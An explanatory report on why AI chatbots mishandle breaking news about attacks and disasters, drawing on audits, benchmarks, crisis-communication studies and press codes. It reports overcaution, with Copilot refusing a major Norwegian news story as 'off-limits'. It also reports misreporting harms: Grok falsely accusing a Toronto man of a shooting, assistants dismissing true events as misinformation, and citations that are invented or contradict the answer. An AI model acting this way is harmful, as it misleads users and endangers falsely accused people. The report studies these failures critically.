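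On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked Perplexity and the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and that Perplexity also denied it, while Claude and Gemini got it right.

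WIRED attributed the denials to ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed. When they asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the fault was in search routing. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) makes this argument and calls the failure a product defect.

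Their conclusion is convincing, although routing wasn't the only difference between the two tests. By 5 January there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have adjusted its system after the bad publicity. But an old training cutoff can't be the whole explanation if the same model answers correctly when it searches.

Searching takes computing power and time, so companies don't run a search for every question, and they don't disclose how they decide when to search. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged one question as "likely fraud" and so probably gave it fewer resources. A question about a tragedy can easily look unrelated to the news. For example, "Why did the train stop at Huntingdon?" contains no date and no word such as "attack", so it could be about a timetable.

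Assistants make far more errors when they don't search. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off in the American and Canadian part of their study, Grok went from fewer than one error a day to about twelve, out of 25 questions. In normal use, assistants may fail to search more often than the study's main results imply, because for those results the researchers turned search on, gave the date in the question and asked for sources.

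#### The search finds the wrong pages

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| The search found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer came in a format that the scoring could not read | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
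| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, group or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave old information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes, both faults of retrieval, make up 71.5% of the errors. The shares are uncertain because all three judges agreed on only a little over half the cases. Some answers in the second row may be correct though they were marked wrong, because they matched a different source from the BBC article. For a death toll, that source might be more recent than the article.

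Better search can make a large difference without any change to the model. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested some models on *LiveNewsBench*, a regularly updated set of hard questions about recent news, using both their own search software and the AI companies'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' software and 40% with Anthropic's, while GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' software and 90% with OpenAI's. The comparison is not fair, because the researchers could not control how many searches the companies' systems ran. With the researchers' software, Claude's score rose from 53.5% with one search to 82% with up to five.

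Some reliable news sites also restrict AI crawlers. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened to sue over unauthorised copying. In the audit, Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, while Grok linked to it in 28.5% of its answers. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that this reflects differences in compliance with the BBC's restrictions as much as differences in search quality. Missing the BBC's coverage usually matters little because other outlets carry the same facts, but in the first hour after an attack there may not be another reliable account yet.

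Rumour has an advantage in that hour. If someone asks who the attacker is, a post that gives a full name matches the question better than a police statement that names no one. None of these studies measured this directly, but their findings are consistent with it. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NewsGuard found in 2025 that assistants had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news once they could search the web and stopped declining questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

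Answers with links can still contain these errors. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers in the audit but ranked fifth of the six assistants for accuracy. Across all six, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often an assistant cited sources and how often it was right.

#### The assistant merges reports from different hours

Even when a search finds only reputable pages, the answer can be muddled because the pages were written at different times, as they were after the attacks in New Orleans and Huntingdon. The model has to check when each page was written and work out which figures have been replaced.

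When an assistant searches the web, it typically gets a list of titles with a few lines from each page, and it tends to answer from those lines. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro ran 3.4 searches per question but opened only 0.6 pages. A short extract can easily include a death toll without the time of the count, or a claim about a suspect without the correction two paragraphs later.

Confused dates account for only 1.8% of the errors in the audit. The researchers think the true share is higher, because many such mistakes were counted in the row for related pages with different details. Some models, for instance, mistook an article's date for the date of the event. The quiz also asked about many details that do not change from hour to hour, so the poor answers about the Myanmar death toll are probably a better guide to how assistants handle an unfolding tragedy.

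#### The model does not believe the news

The last kind of error can occur even when the search succeeds. A model trained on text in which Maduro is president and Charlie Kirk is alive can treat reports that contradict this as fiction. Perplexity's answer about Venezuela stated that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and suggested that reports to the contrary came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Grok called the Kirk video a meme, even though the same reply reported his death as confirmed.

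Suzgun and colleagues found a milder form of this in ordinary news. In 8.2% of the errors, the model found the evidence but relied on its own reasoning or earlier beliefs instead. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, even though it was among the most accurate models overall. Trusting old knowledge over a new page is often sensible because many pages are wrong, but it fails when an event is both shocking and true, as most tragedies are.

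The wording of such denials can add to the harm. CJR points out that someone who has read a true report and then hears from an assistant that it is misinformation may conclude that they have been manipulated. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking the assistant to look at the evidence and sources usually brings a better second answer. This only helps people who already doubt the first answer.

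### What the tests leave out

Scoring thousands of answers requires questions with one correct answer, and few questions about an unfolding tragedy have one. LiveNewsBench instructs the model that writes its questions to avoid any whose answer may change over time. This excludes questions about a rising death toll, and often those about the number of attackers or the motive. Its questions can draw on articles published up to eleven days after the event, and it drops a question if a second attempt to answer it from the same articles gives a different result.

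These rules are reasonable for testing search skills. Zhang and colleagues say they did not study answers that change, and they are working on a version of their benchmark that includes them. For now, a score of 90% on the benchmark shows that an assistant can find facts reporters already agree on.

Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants much closer to the event, usually within a day of publication, but each of their ordinary questions also had one right option. That option was never "not yet known", so an assistant that abstained would have lost the mark, and this kind of scoring rewards guessing. The ordinary questions also had true premises. On a separate set with false premises, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%.

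The scores also count all mistakes equally. An assistant loses one mark for giving the wrong time for a car crash in Kanpur, and would lose the same for naming an innocent man as a murderer. Attaching a fact to the wrong person caused only 4.5% of the errors in the audit, but after a massacre that mistake is the most likely to bring threats to somebody's family. None of these studies checked whether an answer would have helped a person in danger, who needs the advice to stay indoors before any details about the suspect.

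The age of the models in the BBC audit is a smaller problem. They came out between March and December 2025, and current models may well search better. But better search would not settle a fact that the police are still investigating. To test how assistants handle such facts, researchers would have to ask the same questions every hour from the first reports onwards, record what officials had confirmed by then, and give full marks for "nobody knows yet" for as long as it was true.

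## What does crisis-communication research say about speaking before the facts are known?

Researchers have studied how officials answer questions about unfolding tragedies and how the public reacts. The usual advice is to speak early, say plainly what nobody knows yet, and give people something useful to do. Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does little to reduce trust in a speaker, while a false claim can keep influencing people after a correction. But few researchers have tested the advice in real emergencies, and it is meant for officials rather than chatbots, which can draw only on what others have published.

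### The CDC's six principles

Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) is a framework from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Health officials have used it since 2001, according to PR News' *6 Principles of Crisis Communications From CDC*. CDC's *CERC* (2018), the introduction to the manual, lists six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect.

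Being first matters because people often come to prefer the source that reached them first. A CDC official told PR News that people measure all later sources against it, so anyone offering a correction starts at a disadvantage. Being right establishes credibility, and being credible means staying honest under pressure. Empathy and respect build trust and cooperation, and they bear mainly on an assistant's tone. Promoting action means giving people something meaningful to do, which calms anxiety and restores some sense of control.

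The first two principles often conflict. After Charlie Kirk was shot, the university hosting him quickly told students that a suspect was in custody. The gunman was still free, and anyone who believed the message might have stopped hiding too soon.

The CDC says accurate information can include what is not known and what responders are doing to find out. A university could announce within minutes that someone has fired a shot, police are searching for the gunman, and students should stay inside. Speed therefore conflicts mostly with completeness, and an official can give an incomplete account without saying anything false.

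Speed and accuracy can still conflict when people have to act on a claim that may turn out to be wrong. A tsunami centre has to warn people on the coast before the waves arrive. The CDC accepts that people in an emergency may have to make irreversible decisions with incomplete information. That is a good reason to issue a warning early, but not to name a suspect early, because naming the wrong person doesn't make anyone safer.

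The framework is less clear about rumours. CDC lists addressing them as a task for the "maintenance" phase, which follows the initial phase of a crisis. But it also lists failing to counter rumours in real time as one of five pitfalls, along with late information, mixed messages, paternalism and public power struggles. The advice to counter rumours in real time fits recent attacks better. The false accusation against the Toronto banker had spread across X before officials named anyone, so waiting until the maintenance phase would have been too late.

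### How well tested the framework is

The introduction to CDC's CERC manual offers little evidence for the individual principles, although CDC describes CERC as "evidence-based". It cites an article by Barbara Reynolds, CDC's own senior adviser on crisis communication, for the principles as a whole. Only "promote action" has a separate reference, to a paper on recovery from trauma, and the claim that people prefer their first source has none.

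Outside researchers have had doubts too. Miller, Collin and colleagues (2021), in *Being First, Being Right, and Being Credible Since 2002*, note that critics think CERC lacks the coherence and unity to serve as a framework for research. *A Failure to Communicate?* compared American messaging about COVID-19 with CERC's six principles and found that officials had followed them unevenly. This doesn't show that the public would have fared better if officials had followed them consistently.

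The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned a broader search for evidence. Sopory, Day and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating Uncertainty During Public Health Emergency Events*, scanned almost 11,500 titles and abstracts in six languages and kept 46 studies. Only one of the 46 used comparison groups, which researchers need to tell whether one message works better than another. The rest included surveys, interviews and case studies.

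The studies agreed, with some exceptions, that officials should state uncertainties explicitly, consistently and in simple terms. According to *Public health round-up*, WHO's guideline similarly recommends that authorities say what is known and not known at a given time. But agreement is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Infectious disease was also the most common subject, followed by floods and earthquakes, and none of these has a culprit to identify.

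CERC is best treated as sensible advice from experienced practitioners. Researchers have tested one part of it much more thoroughly than the rest, namely whether people stop trusting a speaker who admits to being unsure.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many officials and journalists leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field test on the BBC News website.

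In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how certain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who had produced it.

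The vague sentence lowered average trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. With the range, trust was 4.31, which was not significantly different from the group that saw no uncertainty. In the second experiment, the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They apparently noticed the range but paid little attention to its width.

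The table gives the pooled results of the four experiments, each compared with a text that mentioned no uncertainty. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
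| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

These results favour ranges if the aim is to preserve trust in the number. But after an attack, people should trust an early death toll less if it is unreliable. The communicator's aim is to keep their trust in the source, and even the vague statement had only a small effect on that.

In the third experiment, adding the word "estimated" to a number did not change how uncertain people thought it was. Adding "around" made no difference in the fourth experiment either. An assistant that keeps the word "believed" from the first police statement on the Huntingdon stabbing is being accurate, but many readers may still take the number of life-threatening injuries as a fact.

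In the field test on 15 October 2019, visitors to a BBC article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who took the survey, those shown the range found the number slightly more uncertain than those shown the plain figure, an effect of 0.19. Trust in the number, the statisticians and the journalist did not change measurably.

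This is good evidence that a newsroom can print a range without annoying its readers. It does not confirm that ranges preserve trust better than vague statements, because the BBC article never included the vague sentence that had lowered trust in the online experiments. The article was also about unemployment rates, a calm subject, and the readers who volunteered already trusted the statisticians.

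Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the experiment in conditions closer to an unfolding tragedy, the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source, while the vague statement lowered it by 0.12 points.

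In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 British adults estimates of daily COVID-19 deaths. Some read only that the current average was about 555, while others also saw a range from 439 to 698. The range didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make the number seem more uncertain. People may have kept their trust partly because they didn't take in the uncertainty, so giving a range may do more to protect the speaker's reputation than to inform the reader.

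Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with an average effect close to zero. Individually, 23 of the studies had also found no effect. Only seven were free of major flaws in method, and those gave the same result. Most of the 28 used invented situations with no real communicator. Kerr and colleagues do cite an experiment in which giving a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

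The kind of uncertainty seems to matter more than its presence. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it (−0.12). Both effects are tiny, but they suggest that "the mayor and the FBI disagree about whether this was terrorism" may be less credible to readers than "investigators do not know yet". After the New Orleans attack, only the first sentence would have been true, so an assistant would have had to report the disagreement even if that made it less credible.

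People's existing opinions may also affect how they react to stated uncertainty. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to trust a message less if it expressed uncertainty about evidence that fitted their beliefs. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern in their experiment on immigration figures. If Dries and colleagues are right, people who already feel sure of an attacker's motive will be the least satisfied to hear that nobody knows it.

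The best argument for admitting uncertainty early is that it limits the loss of trust when the facts change. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people heard a government representative talk about a vaccine and later learned that it worked less well than stated. Trust fell in general, but it fell less among those who had first heard an uncertain message. Most early facts about an attack will need revising, so this benefit probably outweighs a small loss of trust on the first day.

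### What a correction leaves behind

If the first claim turns out to be false, the harm depends largely on how well a correction works. False claims can keep influencing people even after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

In the standard experiment, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, often a warehouse fire. An early statement attributes the fire to carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one retracts that claim. They then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Other groups read the story without the correction or without the false cause, so researchers can measure how much of the false claim's effect the correction removes.

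Correcting a false explanation of an event usually removes only part of its influence. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the pattern: people who read a correction rely on the false explanation less than those who don't, but often more than those who never heard it, even when they remember the correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* adds that this can happen even when people are warned in advance that misinformation tends to persist.

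Misinformation has only a small influence on average after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, or when the correction came late. They worked better when they came from the original source.

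All of these conditions were unfavourable for the Toronto man. Grok attributed the accusation to major news outlets, many people repeated it, and a correction posted as a reply on X may never have reached the people who had read the earlier replies.

Accusations may also be harder to undo than praise. In an experiment reported in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections cancelled the effect of positive misinformation on people's attitudes, but some of the effect of negative misinformation remained. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative misinformation had affected attitudes more to begin with.

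A false accusation is also harder to correct while the crime is unsolved. In 1994, the psychologists Johnson and Seifert found that a correction of the warehouse story worked better if it gave another cause for the fire. "It wasn't him, it was this other man" should therefore work better than "it wasn't him". But while police are still searching, nobody can name the other man, so that correction is unavailable in the hours when the false name spreads fastest.

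The effect may be larger or smaller for real accusations than for invented fires. Even if the average effect is small, someone whose name has reached millions may receive threats if only a few of those readers go on believing the accusation. An assistant should not repeat a name from unverified posts, even with the caveat "this is unconfirmed", because the reader may remember the name and forget the caveat.

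### Why rumours fill the gap

Withholding a name doesn't stop people from looking for one. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Allport and Postman proposed that the amount of rumour depends on the importance of a subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so there is no rumour if either is zero. A nearby attack will be very important to people whatever a communicator says, so the communicator can only reduce the ambiguity.

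Later researchers added anxiety to the formula. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani gave a more sympathetic account of people who spread rumours, describing rumour in *Improvised News* (1966) as a collective attempt to work out what is happening when official news falls short. Sopory and colleagues likewise found that people who lack information in an emergency look for it in every available source. Someone who passes on a false name may be trying to help the neighbours stay safe.

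Studies of real attacks support parts of this account. *Community Intelligence and Social Media Services* (Oh, Agrawal and Rao, 2013) analysed Twitter posts about the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a 2012 shooting in Seattle and a series of car recalls. Information without a clear source contributed most to rumour, followed by personal involvement, while anxiety had a smaller effect. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) traced three false rumours on Twitter after the Boston Marathon bombing. People posted corrections, but the rumours spread far more widely.

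After the school shooting in Bend, a false name for the suspect appeared on X before police had named anyone. The police may have had good reasons for holding back, since newsrooms have similar rules about naming suspects, but their silence left the suspect's identity open to speculation.

Some rumours begin as deliberate lies. Somebody apparently invented the accusation against the Toronto man to make money, and it spread partly because people wanted an explanation.

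The research suggests that an assistant responds poorly if it flatly refuses to answer "Who did it?" A refusal leaves the user uncertain and sends them to look elsewhere. The assistant would do better to say that police have arrested a 16-year-old but have not released a name, and that any name circulating online did not come from them. This answers part of the question, attributes the information to police and repeats no accusation.

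### What carries over to an assistant

CDC wrote its principles for spokespeople of organisations responding to an emergency. A police chief, for example, can find out whether officers have arrested someone, decide when to announce it, and tell everyone at the same press conference. An assistant can only pass on what the chief has said.

"Be first" therefore makes little sense as a goal for an assistant. If it reports something before any official or reporter has, the information came from a rumour or the model's own guess. But the assistant may be the first source a user consults, and if people do judge later reports against the first one they hear, an early error will be harder to correct. Speed is still valuable for safety advice that the authorities have already issued.

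CDC tells officials to give different information to people inside and outside a disaster zone, which is hard to do in a single announcement. An assistant, which talks to one person at a time, can begin with the official safety advice and ask whether the user is nearby. But separate conversations can produce the mixed messages that CDC warns against, as Grok's did over the Hawaii tsunami warning.

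People may also react differently to uncertainty when it comes from a machine. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 participants medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some of the system's wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

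Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the explanations were reworded to match the model's internal confidence. For breaking news, this supports keeping answers short while little is known, since a long, smooth answer may convince readers that the facts are settled.

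Both experiments used questions with known answers, and a model being unsure of an exam answer is different from a crime that no one has solved yet. If an assistant says "I'm not sure who did it," the user could infer that someone else is sure. "Police have not identified anyone" is more accurate and makes it clear that searching further won't help. But it is impersonal, and Kim's result suggests that impersonal wording may be easier to ignore.

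An assistant could express uncertainty in numbers instead of words, and people do respond to numbers. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI (2025)*, participants who saw percentage estimates for two AI models placed clearly more trust in the model with the more favorable percentages. But percentages work only if they have a sound basis. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty (2025)* warns that numbers from a machine can imply precision the machine does not have. An assistant that called an attack "70% likely to be terrorism" would be making up a statistic.

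The finding in favour of numerical ranges therefore applies to only a few of the questions people ask after an attack. An assistant can report a range for the death toll if officials have given one, but a range can't express doubt about which of two suspects is guilty. The nearest equivalent is to say exactly what is missing: "Police have arrested two men and have not said whether either of them did it." In the experiments, the sentence that lowered trust was much vaguer and gave no reason for the doubt. Kerr and colleagues cite a study of British economic figures in which a more specific caveat, that new information would probably lead to a revision, had no effect on trust in the source. That is only one result, on a dull subject, but it suggests that a specific caveat need not lower trust.

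The biggest difference between an assistant and an official is that the assistant rarely returns to correct itself. Police can hold another press conference, and many of the same people will hear it, but someone who asks an assistant about the event may never ask again, and may forward the answer to relatives hours later. An assistant therefore has more reason than an official to hold back a claim that would do lasting harm if it proved wrong. It can include the time with other claims, as in "as of 4:30 pm, police say they have no one in custody", so that later readers can see how old the information is.

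## Which newsroom rules for breaking news apply to an assistant?

Most newsroom rules about wording and restraint apply to an assistant unchanged. It can attribute claims, leave out unconfirmed names and avoid guessing at a motive. Rules about gathering news don't apply directly, because an assistant can't call a police station and has to judge whether somebody else has. Correcting mistakes is the hardest duty to carry over, since most assistants can't reach a user who has already left with a wrong answer.

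### Where the rules come from

The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) decides complaints against the British newspapers, magazines and websites it regulates. IPSO's *Guidance on reporting major incidents* applies its code to terrorist attacks, natural disasters and other events with mass loss of life, and describes several cases in which newsrooms made mistakes in a hurry.

The best-known American code, from the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), is voluntary and unenforceable. SPJ (2014) set out four principles: seek truth and report it, minimise harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. In October 2026, 93% of voting members approved a revision that keeps all four, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The topics it changes include machine-generated content, verification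 and fairness in reporting on allegations, so the 2014 wording is no longer current.

The revision committee avoided the term "AI" in its August draft so that the code would not become outdated quickly. Instead, it wrote that journalists are responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used", as CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports. No journalist checks an assistant's answer to a question about an attack, so that responsibility can only fall on the company that provides the assistant.

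SPJ's 2014 code also warned that speed does not excuse inaccuracy. Newsrooms find this hard to follow because a rival may publish while they are still checking. An assistant answers only when someone asks, and it loses nothing by being the last to report a suspect's name.

### Rules an assistant can follow as they stand

Attribution is the easiest rule to adopt. When an assistant writes "Police say several people have died" instead of asserting the deaths itself, readers know who made the claim and can judge it.

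The two codes differ on unconfirmed claims. SPJ told journalists to verify information before releasing it. IPSO allows newspapers to publish eyewitness accounts before official confirmation, as long as readers can see that they are unconfirmed. IPSO's version is more realistic for the first hour, when witnesses may be the only source, but it is easy to get wrong. During a scare at Oxford Circus in London in 2017, express.co.uk ran a headline about a gunman running amok. People had reported hearing shots, but there had been none, and the headline did not mark the gunman as unconfirmed. IPSO warns that such mistakes can cause panic and put people in danger.

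An assistant probably needs a mix of the two rules. It can pass on "witnesses told reporters they heard shots", because someone nearby may want to take cover and a false alarm usually does them little harm. It should follow SPJ's stricter rule for an accusation against a person, because labeling the accusation "unconfirmed" does little to protect the accused.

An assistant can also copy the habit of checking when a post was written. During the same Oxford Circus scare, Mail Online relied on a days-old tweet to report that police had surrounded a lorry. IPSO upheld the complaint because the website had not checked the tweet's time stamp. An assistant can make this check instantly if it receives the time of a post along with its text.

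SPJ asked journalists to weigh a suspect's right to a fair trial against the public's right to know, and to "consider the implications" of identifying suspects before they face charges. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026) notes that this was the only passage in SPJ's code to deal directly with crime reporting. IPSO's guidance on major incidents has a good deal on naming victims but doesn't discuss naming suspects.

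An assistant answering thousands of people needs a firmer default than "consider the implications," which may be enough for an editor who can discuss one name with colleagues and a lawyer. For example, the assistant could give no name until police or prosecutors have released it. Even then, it should say whether the person has been arrested, charged or convicted. If police publish the name and picture of a wanted man because he is dangerous, the assistant should pass them on with the official advice, because they help people stay safe in a way that a name from a viral post does not.

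It can be wrong to name someone who has died, even accurately, before their family knows. After an attack in Tunisia, the Lincolnshire Echo reported that a local woman had been killed, on the word of someone close to her family. Her relatives knew only that she had been injured. IPSO found a serious breach of its rule on grief because the paper could not show that it had made sure the family knew. A victim's sister could learn of the death the same way if she asked an assistant about the attack and it listed the dead. The assistant should therefore name victims only after officials or the family have done so publicly, and it should not infer from a social media tribute that someone has died.

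Neither code has a specific rule about motive, but IPSO requires newspapers to distinguish comment, conjecture and fact. A motive that investigators have not established is conjecture. A guess based on the attacker's name, religion or choice of target can also turn readers against people who had nothing to do with the crime. If the FBI calls an attack terrorism, an assistant can report that the FBI called it that.

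Graphic detail calls for more judgement. IPSO accepts that powerful pictures can show the scale of an incident, but warns that distressing details of people's injuries may breach the rules on privacy and shock. SPJ told journalists to avoid "pandering to lurid curiosity". A newspaper has to publish one version for every reader, but an assistant can leave injuries out of its first answer and describe them plainly if the user has a reason to ask.

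### Attackers' names and the fear of imitation

People who want the media to leave attackers unnamed argue that some attackers hope to become famous, and that fame encourages others. Neither code bars naming them. SPJ's only concern about names was the period before charges, and IPSO asks editors to think carefully about publishing an attacker's methods or propaganda.

According to IPSO, police and national security organisations fear that detailed reports of methods could help or inspire other attackers, and that repeating propaganda could lend it credibility. IPSO cites no study. Claims about imitation are hard to test because a second attack soon after a heavily reported first one may be imitation, a response to the same grievance or coincidence. Even if coverage contributed, it would be unclear whether the attacker's name, the method or the amount of attention was responsible.

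The case against describing methods doesn't depend much on that evidence. Few readers need to know how someone built a bomb or got past a barrier, and an assistant can't tell a curious user from one who plans to copy the attack. The public has a stronger interest in names, since people may want to follow the trial or ask whether police missed a warning. A sensible compromise is to give an officially released name when someone asks for it, and otherwise to write "the attacker" or "the accused". An assistant doesn't have to fill a news page, so it can leave out the attacker's manifesto and photo.

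### When ten pages are one source

Journalists try to confirm important claims with independent sources, because two people who found something out separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. An assistant can look for the same confirmation, but it has to rely on other people's reporting.

The web makes one report look like many. News agencies such as AFP sell stories to newspapers and broadcasters, which publish them with few changes, often under their own logos. Suppose an agency's first death toll is wrong one time in five. If a second newsroom counts independently and is also wrong one time in five, both will be wrong only about one time in 25, and they will rarely give the same wrong number. If ten newsrooms copy the agency instead, the chance that all eleven pages are wrong is still one in five.

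A news agency may have little evidence for a story. After the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, the Daily Star printed a photo of a girl it described as missing, with the wrong name. She had been at home during the attack. The paper had used agency copy, and the agency had relied on a social media account. The Daily Star told IPSO that it had no reason to doubt the information, but IPSO concluded that such a serious claim needed more care. An assistant that found the photo on several news sites would have had even less reason to doubt the claim.

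Reports can also share a source without copying each other. Every newsroom that reported nine life-threatening injuries on the night of the Huntingdon stabbing was relying on the police. Even if reporters from twenty outlets had each written down the number accurately, it would still have been one estimate.

Sometimes several outlets alter a quote in the same way. ChatGPT once quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), several media outlets had published the shorter version, so ChatGPT probably found it there.

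An assistant can look for signs that several reports share a source, such as an agency's name in the byline, whole sentences that match, or an unusual figure that appears everywhere within minutes. It should then cite the original source, such as the agency or the police, rather than the number of pages repeating the claim. If it can't tell whether two reports are independent, it should treat them as one. This will sometimes make a well-confirmed fact sound less certain than it is, but in the first hours that is less harmful than making a poorly confirmed claim sound certain.

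An assistant cannot make some of the checks that reporters can. SPJ told journalists to give the people they write about a chance to respond to allegations. A reporter who phoned the retired banker whom Grok accused of shooting Charlie Kirk would have found him at home in Toronto. Grok could not phone him, which was a good reason not to repeat the accusation.

Official statements need some caution too. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative asks how reporters can rely on police sources while staying sceptical of them. Police are usually a good source for casualty figures, and IPSO points out that they can help correct false ones. They are a weaker source on their own conduct, such as whether officers fired too soon or ignored a warning. An assistant can't cultivate a second source inside the force, but it can say that an account comes from the police and look for reporting that tests it.

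### What broadcasters ask of an assistant

In October 2025, the BBC and the EBU published a toolkit that turns newsroom values into requirements an AI company can test. They published it alongside a study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters rated assistants' answers.

A good answer to a news question has to meet four newsroom rules. It must be accurate, including the exact wording of any quotation. It must give the context readers need, including how certain each claim is. It must separate fact from opinion and say whose opinion it is, and it must give sources for its key claims. On the night of the Huntingdon stabbing, for example, "police have arrested two men" would have been accurate but lacked context.

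The toolkit also describes 38 types of failure, 14 of which concern sourcing, with examples from the broadcasters' tests. Few of the examples involve breaking news, but several show errors that would be dangerous after an attack.

An assistant's answer can sound more certain than the facts allow. ChatGPT, for instance, called Marine Le Pen's situation "a turning point in French politics" without attributing that judgment to anyone. The same habit could lead an assistant to present an early police theory as the established explanation of a massacre.

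Treating a source's silence as a denial may be a worse error. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject from a Georgian broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The same reasoning could turn "police have not mentioned a second attacker" into "police say there was no second attacker", and someone may leave a hiding place because of it.

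In another failure, ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case, although Norwegian news outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age. Copilot made the opposite mistake when it refused to discuss one of Norway's biggest stories, in which a doctor in a small town was accused of abusing patients, and told the user that the subject was "off-limits". An assistant can avoid both mistakes by explaining the charges and leaving out the victims' names. If a company blocks the whole subject to keep victims' names private, its assistant will refuse to discuss important news, as Copilot did.

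The toolkit doesn't rank failures by harm. When someone asked ChatGPT why eastern Germans vote for the AfD party, it replied with a guide to restaurants in Kyiv. The toolkit lists this failure on the same level as naming a child. The EBU describes the toolkit as a contribution to a conversation, not the last word. To use it for unfolding tragedies, a company would have to rank the failures itself, with false accusations and wrong safety advice near the top.

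### Why a link is not proof

A link shows only that the assistant has pointed to a page. Nearly a third of the answers in the broadcasters' study had a significant sourcing problem, and the toolkit shows how varied these problems are.

Assistants sometimes cite pages that do not contain the claim. Perplexity wrote that the German news site Tagesschau described Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian, but the page it cited had no such description. A cited page can also contradict the answer. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope and cited a source that correctly reported his death and the election of Leo XIV. Other links led to articles that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed them would think it had quietly deleted its coverage of divisive subjects.

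More links do not solve the problem. When NRK asked about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, Perplexity listed 19 links but cited only three of them in its answer. Gemini once supported a statement about Greenland by linking to a Gemini conversation, so its source was also AI-generated text.

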